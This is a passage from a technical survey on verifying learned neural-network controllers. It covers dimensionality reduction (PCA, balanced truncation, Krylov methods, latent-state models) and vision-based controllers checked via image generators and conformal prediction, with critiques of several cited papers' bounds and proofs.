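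Their classifier includes the projection, and its guarantee covers changes of any size in the discarded directions along with a limited change in the retained components. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, because the method adds random noise to the components and estimates the most likely answer from samples. A sound verifier applied to the components would remove this limitation but may not scale to 450 of them.

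Variance is a riskier starting point for a controller because good control can keep an important variable nearly constant. Suppose one state follows x⁺ = 1.1x + u, and the controller applies u = −0.6x, which halves the state at every step. The state barely varies in the training runs, so PCA is likely to discard it. Without the −0.6x term, the state follows x⁺ = 1.1x, and a deviation of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. A sound closed-loop analysis would include this growth, so discarding the state could make the controller fail but would not lead to a false proof.

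An engineer can instead compare several values of k in three respects:

1. **Task performance.** Retrain the controller on k components and simulate the closed loop from many starting states, including rare situations such as a raised warning flag. This gives the smallest k worth considering.
2. **Error bounds.** If the projection is built in, compute the half-widths δᵢ, or use the exact zonotope of components. If the original controller has to stay, compute the residual bound over the whole allowed input set. Its length can only shrink or stay the same as k grows, although the residual of a single coordinate may grow.
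3. **Verification time.** Run about five steps of the closed-loop analysis for each remaining k, and record both the running time and the width of the sets.

The best choice is usually the smallest k that performs well enough, because it leaves the most time for splitting. If the residual bound is too large at that k, adding components may help if the analysis stays fast enough. Sometimes no value of k works. In the digit study, two components gave a structure with only 51 nodes but poor accuracy. About 78 components preserved most of the accuracy, but halving the range of each would produce 2⁷⁸ (about 3 × 10²³) boxes.

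An important input with low variance doesn't have to go through PCA. The engineer can pass the warning flag or the unstable state to the controller unchanged and compress only the rest. Each exception adds one controller input and has zero residual.

In a closed loop, the built-in projection is an affine layer at the front of the controller, so a tool can propagate a zonotope of states through it exactly. The plant keeps all its states, which are harder to compress because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that determine how the plant moves (see "Replacing a large plant with a smaller model").

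### Recent uses in controller verification

No published closed-loop proof from 2025 or 2026 seems to rely on a PCA projection built into a learned controller. A related method simplifies the inputs by rounding them. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) analyses controllers that divide the input space into boxes and give one fixed command in each, so the verifier doesn't have to bound neurons over a range of inputs. The paper cites earlier experiments in which even coarse rounding often reduced performance only slightly on standard control tasks.

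Combining PCA with rounding could greatly reduce the number of boxes. With ten levels per dimension, twelve inputs give 10¹² boxes, while six components give 10⁶. The proof would apply only if the controller performed both the projection and the rounding.

Recent reachability research uses PCA mainly to choose the shape of a set. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) apply it to a model's prediction errors in *PCA-DDReach* and obtain guarantees that hold with a stated probability (see "Controllers that read cameras or lidar"). In generator reduction, PCA can rotate the enclosing box to align with the directions in which the discarded generators extend furthest, which can make the box tighter without affecting soundness.

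The two generators from the earlier example, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.04), point roughly along the diagonal. A box along their PCA directions has half-widths of about 0.213 and 0.017, and less than a sixth of the area of the ordinary box. For the difference of the two coordinates, it gives a half-width of 0.036, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary box and a true value of 0.02.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, use this method for linear systems whose equations are unknown. They compute a set of all models consistent with noisy measurements, and applying this set multiplies the number of generators at every step. Rotating the coordinates before each reduction and rotating them back afterwards gave sets whose volumes were orders of magnitude smaller, with similar numbers of generators. They prove that the reduced set always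 contains the original. None of the systems they study has a learned controller.

PCA isn't always the best way to reduce generators. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) compares it with three other standard methods on eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamics. The paper's own method uses a prediction one time step ahead to determine whether each generator should be enclosed in a box or covered by enlarging the remaining generators. It produced tighter final sets than the best of the four standard methods in almost all scenarios and took about 10 per cent longer on average. It did worse on benchmarks where, according to the paper, its prediction was inaccurate.

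## Replacing a large plant with a smaller model

Using PCA to shrink the controller's inputs doesn't reduce the number of plant states. If a trial run spends most of its time on the plant, the engineer can analyse a plant model with fewer states and account for the difference between the two models. This technique is established for stable linear plants and comes with error bounds. A neural controller makes the loop nonlinear, so extending the bounds to the loop requires new arguments or stronger assumptions.

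### Cutting down a linear plant

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, study plants of the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx,

where the input u can vary freely within given limits and y contains the few outputs that the safety property mentions. The reduced model has the same form but fewer states. Given the same inputs, it should produce nearly the same outputs.

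Their method, balanced truncation, computes one matrix that measures how strongly the inputs drive each direction of the state space and another that measures how strongly each direction affects the outputs. It then changes coordinates so that both become the same diagonal matrix, whose entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … rank the new states by how much they contribute to the input-output behavior. The method keeps the first k states and deletes the rest. Each new state is a combination of old ones, so this can work even when every original state matters.

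A small plant shows where the error comes from without a change of coordinates:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −10x₂ + u, y = x₁ + 0.1x₂.

If u stays between −1 and 1 and x₂ starts within 0.1 of zero, x₂ remains within 0.1 of zero and contributes at most 0.01 to the output. Deleting x₂ therefore leaves a one-state model with an output error of at most 0.01.

For larger plants, Tran and colleagues separately bound the error from the starting state, with the input at zero, and the error from the input, with the starting state at zero. Because the plant is linear, the total error is the sum of the two. In the small plant, each part is at most 0.01, so the bound is 0.02. This is twice the true limit because the two parts don't reach their largest values at the same time.

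The input part has a general formula. It is at most

2·[(2k + 1)σₖ₊₁ + (2k + 3)σₖ₊₂ + … + (2n − 1)σₙ]

times the largest input, where n is the original number of states. The weights grow with n, so the bound is useful for a large plant only if the σ values fall quickly.

### Enlarging the unsafe set

Suppose the small plant is unsafe when y ≥ 2. With an error bound of 0.02, the reduced model has to avoid every output of 1.98 or more. When a limit involves several outputs, their errors add up. If safety requires 3y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 5 and the outputs have errors of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the reduced model has to satisfy

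3y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 5 − 3δ₁ − 2δ₂.

An ordinary reachability tool can check this. If the check is inconclusive, the engineer adds a state to the reduced model and tries again.

Tran and colleagues used the tool SpaceEx to compute reachable sets over a 20-second period, with a limit of two hours per run. The times below for the smaller model include the time taken to build it.

| Plant | States | States kept | Output error bound | Safety limit | Reduced model | Full model |
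|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 48 | 6 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 44 s | 893 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 10 | 0.033 | 12 | 595 s | Over 2 hours |
| Space station, third output | 270 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 85 s | Over 2 hours |
| FOM, a standard test plant | 1,006 | 20 | 1.3 | 45 | 143 s | Over 2 hours |

A reduced model can be quick to verify but too inaccurate to be useful. For the building, the error bound is larger than the safety limit, so the enlarged unsafe set includes an output of zero, and the six-state model probably can't prove anything. The 1,006-state plant looks much better, with an error of about 3 per cent of the limit, but the paper doesn't report a verification result for it.

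It does give one for the space station, a 270-state model like the one Everett and colleagues used. The errors in the three outputs are at most 0.00044, 0.00028 and 0.0003. The third output has to stay within 0.0005 of zero, so the reduced model has to keep it within 0.0002. The ten-state model met this and all the other tightened limits, so the verdict was "safe".

That verdict is not fully rigorous. The formula for the input part gave 1.7, which is 3,400 times the limit on the third output, so Tran and colleagues estimated this part by simulation and got at most 0.00009. They suggest enlarging simulated bounds by an assumed percentage to cover numerical errors, but they report the total without this enlargement. The printed formula for the other part also lacks a square root that its proof requires. Without the square root, the bound is too small whenever the vector of output weights has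 length less than 1. If the experiment used the printed formula, the verdict needs rechecking.

### A billion states without a reduced model

In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) keep the full plant and compute only the part of its behaviour that the safety check needs. Their plants follow ẋ = Ax + b with a constant b. Adding a state that always equals 1 absorbs b into A, so the state at time t is e^(At)x₀, where x₀ is the initial state. With a million states, the matrix exponential e^(At) has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 TB.

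Suppose i numbers are enough to describe the start set, so that x₀ = Ez for a vector z of length i, and the safety property involves o outputs, y = Cx. The check then needs only the product

C e^(At) E,

which has o × i entries. At each time step, a linear program uses this small matrix to find out whether any allowed z leads to an unsafe y. The tool never stores the reachable set in the full state space.

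The tool also avoids computing the full matrix exponential. Simulating the plant from each column of E gives the columns of e^(At)E, and simulating with the transpose of A from each row of C gives the rows of Ce^(At). Either result is enough to compute Ce^(At)E with one more multiplication, so the tool needs only as many simulations as the smaller of i and o.

Krylov methods make these simulations fast. Starting from a vector v, the tool computes v, Av, A²v and so on, and turns the first k of these into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix V. A k × k matrix H describes how A acts within the space they span. Then

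e^(At)v ≈ ‖v‖ V e^(Ht) e₁,

where e₁ is the first unit vector. The only operation on the large matrix is multiplying it by a vector, which takes little work if most entries of A are zero. The tool increases k until an error bound falls below 10⁻⁶. Each simulation has its own V and H, so the method doesn't produce one smaller plant that an engineer could reuse.

The billion-state problem models heat spreading through a block, using a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points. One number describes the uncertain temperature of the heated region, and the only output is the temperature at the centre. The matrix A is symmetric, so each new Krylov vector depends only on the previous two, and the tool can record each vector's effect on the output and then delete the vector. Storing all the vectors would have taken about 46 TB, while the machine had 160 GB. The paper gives two running times, about 13 hours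 in its table of results and about 30 hours in the text.

A large start set is manageable if there are few outputs. In another test, Bak and colleagues combined 2.7 million copies of a helicopter model into a plant with 76 million states, of which 22 million could start anywhere in an interval. The safety property concerned one average over all the helicopters, and the run took 79 minutes.

The method therefore needs a sparse A, constant forcing, and either few outputs or a low-dimensional start set. Symmetry is optional but saves a lot of memory. The results are numerical and not strictly sound, because the tool checks safety only at the time steps and doesn't enclose rounding errors.

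### What a neural controller changes

Both methods work because a linear plant's response to a sum of causes is the sum of its responses to each cause. A loop with a neural controller doesn't have this property.

An engineer can still apply balanced truncation by treating the command as a free input within the actuator's limits. This is sound, but it can succeed only if the plant is safe whatever the controller does, so it does not help verify the controller.

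The alternative is to connect the controller to the reduced model. It then reads slightly wrong outputs and gives slightly wrong commands, which cause further output errors. Let δ be the error bound for identical inputs, and e the largest error in the closed loop. If the controller's command changes by at most K per unit of output, and the reduced model's output changes by at most g per unit of command, then

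e ≤ δ + gKe, so e ≤ δ/(1 − gK) if gK is below 1.

With δ = 0.01 and g = 0.5, a controller with K = 1 doubles the error to 0.02, and one with K = 1.9 raises it to 0.2. At K = 2 the argument gives no bound. This is a serious limit because trained networks can have steep slopes.

The balanced-truncation method of Tran and colleagues also requires the plant to be stable without the controller, which excludes the many plants that would crash or fall over without one. The outputs must also include everything the controller reads, so if it reads all 270 states, the method can reduce the dimension only slightly.

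Samari, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification*, build a reduced model of an unknown linear plant from two recorded trajectories and prove a bound on the output error. The bound holds only if the engineer designs a controller for the reduced model and uses a formula called the interface map to convert its commands into commands that make the real plant follow the reduced model. A network trained directly on the full plant doesn't use this map, so the bound doesn't apply to it. The proof also assumes noise-free data.

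The obstacle for Krylov methods is that a controller changes the forcing at every step, so no single matrix exponential describes the run. If the plant is linear and each command stays fixed until the next reading, its outputs are still weighted sums of the starting state and all past commands. A Krylov method could compute these weights for a very large plant, so that a verifier would have to follow only the outputs and commands. The verifier would still have to enclose the network's behaviour at every step. Bak and colleagues tested only affine systems.

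### One compressed state, several successors

Another approach is to use a function, called the encoder, to compress the state of the whole closed loop, and then study how the compressed state, often called the latent state, changes over time. This is difficult because many full states share one latent state and may later have different ones.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, give this example:

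x⁺ = x + y, y⁺ = 0.1x − y, with latent state z = x + y.

Adding the two equations gives z⁺ = 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z = 1.1 and the second to z = 0. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the latent state z = 1 can move anywhere in [0, 1.1]. A model that maps this state to a single successor, such as the midpoint 0.55, could pass a safety check that the real system fails.

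The system does have a combination of x and y whose current value determines its next value. For w = 2.05x + y, the next value is about 1.05w, whatever x and y are. PCA isn't designed to find w, because it uses only the positions of the sampled states, not how they change. If x and y tend to rise and fall together in the sampled runs, PCA picks x + y. A nonlinear system may not have any combination like w.

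### Verifying the latent state

Reed and colleagues accept that a latent state has several successors and compute a set that should contain them all. They treat the plant and controller together as an unknown function from one state to the next and learn from sampled pairs of states. The property requires the system to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. The method has five steps:

1. **Train the encoder.** Each latent coordinate is a convex function of the full state. Further constraints on the layers are meant to ensure that the full states sharing a latent state form one connected set. Training rewards encoders whose latent states have tightly grouped successors and preserve distances between full states.
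2. **Map the regions.** The tool samples points in each unsafe region, encodes them, takes the smallest convex set around the results and enlarges it slightly. With high probability, this set contains every latent state that an unsafe state can produce. For the goal, the tool keeps only latent states that no state outside the goal can produce.
3. **Learn the successors.** A hidden variable c distinguishes full states that share a latent state. In the two-state example with z = 1, c could be x, which gives z⁺ = 1.1c for c between 0 and 1. The tool learns z⁺ as a function of z and c, then lets c take every value to get the whole set of successors.
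4. **Build a finite model.** The tool divides the latent space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the predicted successors, widened by the error bound, touch it. Starting from the goal, it marks a safe cell as verified once all its arrows lead to verified cells.
5. **Map the verdict back.** If a cell is verified, so is every full state that the encoder sends there. To look up the verdict for a full state, the engineer encodes it and finds its cell.

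The constraints listed for the encoder don't guarantee connected sets. The function ln(1 + eˣ) + ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) + 0.1x satisfies them, but it has the same value at two separate points, 0 and about −0.4. Reed and colleagues also give a check on the encoder's slopes that catches this case. The check matters for step 2, which relies on the encoder's geometry, whereas disconnected successors only make step 3 more conservative.

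In one test the tool compressed three states to two, although the system's motion depends on all three. All three states shrink towards zero. The tool verified nearly all of the latent space in about 11 minutes, but the same approach without compression failed. One state moves so slowly that a cell's successors can include the cell itself, and the tool then can't rule out that the system stays in that cell forever. The encoder removed this problem by mixing slow and fast states.

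### A robot with 24 range readings

In the largest test, a robot moves in a plane towards a goal and must avoid obstacles. Its neural controller takes as input the direction to the goal and 24 distances from a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. The robot's position and the 24 distances form a 26-dimensional state, which the encoder compresses to two dimensions.

Training used 10,000 data points for the encoder and 30,000 for the model of the successors, which predicted from 1,000 stored points. On average, training took about 9 minutes and building the finite model took 104 minutes on a desktop computer. The tool verified 48 per cent of the latent space by area. The verified share of the robot's possible positions may differ, because the encoder may stretch some regions and shrink others.

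The problem is also easier than its 26 dimensions suggest. With fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 readings, so the possible states form a two-dimensional surface. The test shows that the encoder can find such a surface without a model of the sensor. A plant with 26 independent states would be much harder to compress to two.

### What the error bound assumes

Step 3 uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts a function from samples and gives a standard deviation σ for each prediction. The error is at most σB if the true function belongs to a particular class of smooth functions and B bounds its norm, a measure of how large and wiggly the function is. The engineer can derive B from a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes between nearby states. For an unknown system, the engineer has to assume this limit or estimate it from samples. The method also assumes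 enough data to learn the hidden variable c accurately.

The robot doesn't meet the smoothness condition. A lidar reading jumps when the beam passes the edge of an obstacle, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel technically can't model such a function. They argue that the successor sets still form a continuous model that includes the jumps. More generally, they assume that the class contains a function extremely close to the true one. Such a function may exist, but its norm can be enormous, and too small a value of B invalidates the error bound.

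Each experiment also assumes that the system can't leave the region under study. The reported confidence of at least 99.99 per cent covers only the sampling in step 2, and the paper gives the allowed failure probability as 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻⁴ in another. The verdict therefore holds with high probability if the assumptions about the learned model are true, but it is not sound.

### A single successor with an error margin

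Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, use a latent model with one successor and bound how far it can be wrong. If E is the encoder, f the closed loop and f_z the latent model, the mismatch is

γ = the largest value of ‖E(f(x)) − f_z(E(x))‖ over all full states x in the region.

In the two-state example, the best latent model is z⁺ = 0.55z. At z = 0, the true successor can be anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, so γ is 1.1. A γ of this size is too large to be useful for a state that ranges from −2 to 2, so the method needs an encoder whose output nearly determines the next latent state.

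To prove stability, the engineer finds a function V that is zero at the target and shrinks by a factor ρ at each step of the latent model. If V changes by at most L per unit of z, the real system satisfies

V⁺ ≤ ρV + Lγ,

so V eventually settles at or below Lγ/(1 − ρ). Barrier functions get a similar margin, which keeps the system safe for all time.

Lutkus and colleagues compressed a cart-pole system from four states to two and designed a controller that reads only the latent state. They estimated L = 25.6, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, so if V starts at 6.71 or less, it should settle to about 3.13 or less. They checked these conditions on a grid of points, and they say the result illustrates the theorem but does not prove that the system is stable.

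Even a valid proof would cover only the latent state. In the two-state example, z is zero at both (1, −1) and (100, −100), so a small latent state doesn't mean that the plant is near its target. The simulated cart-pole did reach its target, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. Safety is easier to transfer to the full plant, because the latent safe set can exclude every latent state that an unsafe full state maps to.

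Their second test uses this with a hand-designed encoder. The two vehicles have six states between them, and the encoder keeps three: the two coordinates of the gap between the vehicles and the heading of the controlled vehicle. The vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. An unknown disturbance of at most 1 creates the mismatch, which requires a margin of 0.5, so the controller keeps them at least 5 units apart. The bounds in this test are derived mathematically, without a learned model or a grid of samples.

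The method from Reed and colleagues can start from recorded data, but its error bound depends on assumptions about an unknown function. The method from Lutkus and colleagues needs a proven value of γ, which means searching the full state space. That search covers only one step of the loop, so a verifier could bound γ with a difference network like the one Xiang and Shao built for two controllers.

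### The states that learned controllers visit

These methods work best if the loop stays close to a low-dimensional set. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, give a reason to expect this when controllers are trained by trial and error. They prove that, under certain conditions, the states such controllers can reach lie on a smooth surface whose dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of commands, however many state variables the plant has. Estimates of this dimension from sampled states in four simulated robot tasks agreed with the bound.

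The result gives a first guess for the number of latent dimensions, not a worst-case bound. The theorem assumes a single starting state and no disturbances, whereas a verification problem has a set of starting states. If 270 coordinates can vary independently at the start, the reachable set has 270 dimensions before the controller acts. The theorem also describes a simplified network with one very wide hidden layer, and the estimates for real networks come only from samples.

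Small deviations from a low-dimensional surface can still grow at every step. For example, PCA may discard an unstable state because good control had kept it nearly constant, and deviations in that state then grow.

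## Controllers that read cameras or lidar

Every analysis so far starts from a known set of controller inputs. If the controller reads the plant's state, that set follows directly from the set of states. If it reads camera images, the set consists of every image the camera could take from those states, and no known formula describes it. One approach replaces the camera with a neural network that a verifier can analyse. Another replaces the image controller with a small controller that reads the state, and estimates from samples how much the two controllers differ.

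### Why a box of pixel values doesn't work

Suppose a camera has five pixels in a row, and the one that shows an obstacle has the value 1 while the others are 0. As the obstacle moves across the view, the camera can produce five different images. A controller computes

u = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

which is the obstacle's position, from 1 to 5. The smallest box that contains all five images lets every pixel vary from 0 to 1 independently. It includes an image with no bright pixels and one with five, so the computed range of u is [0, 15].

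A small box around one image, in which each pixel may vary by 0.01, leaves out the image in which the obstacle has moved by one pixel, because that move changes two pixels by 1. A proof that a network tolerates small pixel changes therefore doesn't cover the vehicle's next position.

Real images depend on the vehicle's state and its surroundings, including the weather and the appearance of the car ahead. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that this makes it hard even to state a requirement about all images of a car five metres ahead. Geometric camera models don't work for complex scenes.

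Lidar can be easier to model than a camera when the surroundings are known. If a flat wall is at distance d, a beam at angle θ to the perpendicular gives a reading of d/cos θ, so in a room with known walls, every reading can be calculated from geometry. When the shapes around the vehicle are unknown, lidar has the same problem as a camera. The experiments here all use cameras or no sensor model, except for the robot with 24 range readings in the previous section.

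### Putting an image generator in front of the controller

A generator is a network g that turns a state x and a few extra numbers z into an image. The numbers in z stand for everything else that affects the image, such as lighting. If C is the controller, the command is

u = C(g(x, z)).

Together, g and C form one network with x and z as inputs. The pixels are values in a hidden layer and vary together as the state changes, so an engineer can verify the network with the tools for state-based controllers.

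Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Their generator was a conditional GAN, which trains two networks against each other. One produces images for given states, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

A proof about the joined network covers every image the generator can produce from the allowed values of x and z. It covers the real vehicle only if the generated images produce every command the real images would. None of the work below proves this for a real camera, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

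### Chaining several steps of the loop

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, they computed a range of commands and then a box of possible next states, and marked every cell the box touched. The next step started from all the marked cells. This method loses the relation between state and command, and marking whole cells enlarges the computed set of states at every step.

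Cai and colleagues reduce both errors. They add the plant to the end of the joined network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. They also chain two or three copies of the generator, controller and plant, and mark cells only at the end of the chain. Each copy has its own z because the surroundings may change between images. With two states and four numbers in z, a chain of three copies has 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 inputs.

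The first test used the taxiing aircraft, whose controller reads a 128-pixel image once a second. From any start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the computed sets shrink until they stop changing. The final set covered 661 cells with the older method, 383 with the plant added, and 240 with two steps chained.

Their harder test is a car that has to brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The controller reads a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels every 0.05 seconds. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In simulations, the car crashed from 3,463 of these cells. The analysis proved no cells safe with one step, 384 with two and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 undecided.

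The one-step analysis fails even for a car that is 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 metres per step, but a car at the edge of a cell can still enter the next one. The analysis then adds that whole cell to the computed set, including its far edge, from which the car can enter another cell at the following step. After a hundred steps, the set reaches the obstacle.

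With fewer images per second, the analysis marks cells fewer times. At ten images per second, only 7.4 per cent of cells remained undecided, and the number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 1.7 per cent. At five, the figures were 3.5 and 4.4 per cent. A controller that runs at half the rate is a different controller, so these proofs don't cover the original. For a version with colour images and a transformer, a more complex type of network, the method proved 5,707 cells safe at ten images per second and left 7.8 per cent undecided.

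### Generators with one image per state

The numbers in z usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which range corresponds to real conditions, and a wide range loosens the bounds. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, leave z out. Their generator turns each state into a single 96 × 96 pixel image. They train it to match the real image and to make the controller give the same command for both.

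On four simulated control tasks, reachable sets computed with a conditional GAN had 2 to 637 times the area of those computed with the new generator, which was also more accurate. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, runs with the new generator differed from runs with the real images by 0.07 per cent of the state range. The difference was 3.05 per cent when the generator was trained without the command term.

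The command term can also keep commands accurate when the generator's images are poor. When Geng and colleagues gave the term 1,000 times its usual weight, the squared image errors were 3 to 11 times as large as without it, yet the commands stayed accurate. Such a generator is fitted to one controller, so it would probably be a poor substitute for the camera with a different controller.

They also measured how much of the over-approximation the generator and controller caused. Their share was 36 to 62 per cent, depending on the task, when the start box was 1 per cent as wide as the full start set in each coordinate, and 83 to 96 per cent when it was 10 per cent as wide. In CLIPPER's tests on state-based controllers, by contrast, the plant caused most of the difficulty. Splitting the start set is therefore especially useful for camera controllers, because the images from a small box of states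 barely differ.

Splitting requires thousands of runs, so the speed of each run matters. The table compares four ways of bounding the joined network on a braking task. "Width" means the width of the computed range for the safety margin, averaged over ten start boxes.

| Method | Width | Seconds per box |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Forward and backward linear bounds | 0.62 | 1.85 |
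| Backward linear bounds (CROWN) | 0.23 | 98 |
| Star sets | 0.21 | 149 |

Geng and colleagues chose the second method for splitting. Interval arithmetic is faster, but it proved nothing on two of the four tasks, even after 68,000 runs on one and 133,000 on the other.

The choice of coordinate to split also matters. For each possible split, their rule simulates the loop from the centre of each half, then picks the split for which the two runs' commands differ most overall. On a cart-pole task, where the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, this left 8 per cent of the start set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22 per cent when every coordinate was halved. The rule often splits the cart's speed, which doesn't appear in a single image but changes where the cart is in later ones.

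A generator that produces one image per state can't represent changes in lighting or weather. A proof that uses it covers only the conditions in the generator's training images, and only to the extent that the generator reproduces those images correctly.

### Generators with physical conditions

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep z but give it a physical meaning. In a colour version of the braking task, z is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, and z adjusts its brightness and colour by rescaling and shifting whole channels. The network has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues used for colour images.

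On test images from a driving simulator, the new generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and the GAN scored 0.49. The comparison is biased towards the new generator, because it received the sun's true altitude for each image while the GAN used the midpoint of z's range. The GAN may also have learned from different scenes, since its training images are unpublished.

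Akinwande and colleagues verify the braking system by first simulating it to look for crashes. They then combine forward analysis, splitting, chained steps and backward analysis from the obstacle ("Following the closed loop over many states and time steps"). The table gives the results for the 10,000 cells at 20 images per second.

| Generator | Analysis | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
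|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Sun altitude, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale rows use the same generator, so the improvement there comes from the analysis. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, while chaining settled three. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

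Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the colour version. They estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the attention network that estimates distance in the original benchmark with a simpler convolutional one. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the analysis proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size, but the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

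Giving z a physical meaning makes the result easier to interpret. A cell marked safe is safe for every altitude of the sun, even if it changes at each step, as long as the generator's images are right. The result doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar road. Akinwande and colleagues tested the generator only on simulated images and have no formal guarantee that it matches a camera. Their bounds also don't account for all rounding errors.

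### Replacing the image controller with smaller ones

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, do without a generator. They assume that engineers can run the real system in a test facility that records the true state along with each image. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the image controller from many starting states, and record the state and the command at each step.
2. Train a small network to predict the command from the state. This is distillation. The training also limits how steep the network is, because steep networks produce wide reachable sets. If one small network can't imitate the controller well enough everywhere, divide the start set and train one for each part.
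3. Compute reachable sets for the small controllers. The paper uses the Taylor-model tool Polar.
4. Run the image controller and the small controller from the same random starts, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any time step.
5. Find a bound on this distance and widen the reachable sets by it. If the widened set at the last step lies inside the goal, the verdict is "safe".

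In one variant, steps 4 and 5 compare commands instead of states, and the tool widens the range of possible commands at every time step.

The bound in step 5 comes from conformal prediction. Suppose 60 random starts give 60 errors, and we draw one more start in the same way. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when we sort all the errors by size. It is therefore no larger than the 58th smallest of the original 60 with probability 58/61, or 95.1 per cent. In general, for k samples and a failure rate α, the bound is the error with rank

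r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For k = 60 and α = 0.05, this gives 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, so r is 58. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. However, r can't be larger than k, so a 5 per cent failure rate needs at least 19 samples, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Geng and colleagues tested the method on controllers that read 64 × 64 pixel images along with a speed. The small controllers have two layers of 20 neurons. Four of these were for the pendulum and the cart-pole, and ten were for the mountain car.

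To check the verdicts, they ran ten simulations from each small cell of the start set and counted the cell as safe if all ten ended in the goal. The true positive rate is the share of these safe cells that the method verified. Precision is the share of "safe" verdicts that agreed with the simulations.

| Task | States | Steps | Method | True positive rate | Precision | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
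| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 30 | Compare runs | 79.4% | 99.9% | 6.2 |
| | | | Compare commands | 40.5% | 99.97% | 6.3 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 60 | Compare runs | 72.1% | 97.9% | 5.8 |
| | | | Compare commands | 26.6% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | Compare runs | 74.5% | 100% | 6.4 |
| | | | Compare commands | 72.4% | 100% | 6.6 |

Conformal prediction without reachability analysis had true positive rates of 66, 47 and 67 per cent on the three tasks. Using several small controllers helped most on the pendulum, where a single controller reached only 47 per cent when comparing runs and 6 per cent when comparing commands.

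On the mountain car, about 2 per cent of the cells that the method classified as safe were unsafe. A sound method would make no such errors. The real share could be higher, because ten simulations can miss an unsafe starting state.

To test less reliable images, Geng and colleagues added random noise to the state before producing each image. On the pendulum, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the true positive rate from 79 to 53 per cent when comparing runs. The "safe" verdicts remained accurate, because noise increases the measured errors, which increases the bound.

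### A random run and the whole reachable set

Conformal prediction supports the claim that, if we draw one start at random from the region, the image controller's run from it stays inside the widened sets with probability at least 95 per cent. *Bridging Dimensions* makes the stronger claim that, with this probability, the widened sets contain the runs from every start in the region. The proof in its appendix invalidly infers the second claim directly from the first.

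Suppose the two controllers' runs differ by 1 for one per cent of the starts and by 0.01 for all the others. The 58th smallest of 60 errors is 1 only if at least three samples come from that one per cent, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise the bound is 0.01. That bound holds for a new random run 99 per cent of the time, but it is a hundred times too small for the other one per cent of starts. Taking more samples at the same failure rate doesn't help, because the bound settles at 0.01. The widened sets may still contain every run if the over-approximation is loose enough, but conformal prediction gives no probability for that.

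Dividing the start set into regions causes another problem. The pendulum has 64 regions, each with its own bound. If we draw one new run from each region and the regions fail independently, the probability that all 64 runs stay within their bounds can be as low as 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent. A simple sum of failure rates guarantees 95 per cent only if each region's rate is at most 0.05/64, which requires at least 1,279 samples per region instead of 60. The paper nevertheless gives a 95 per cent probability that all its "safe" verdicts are right.

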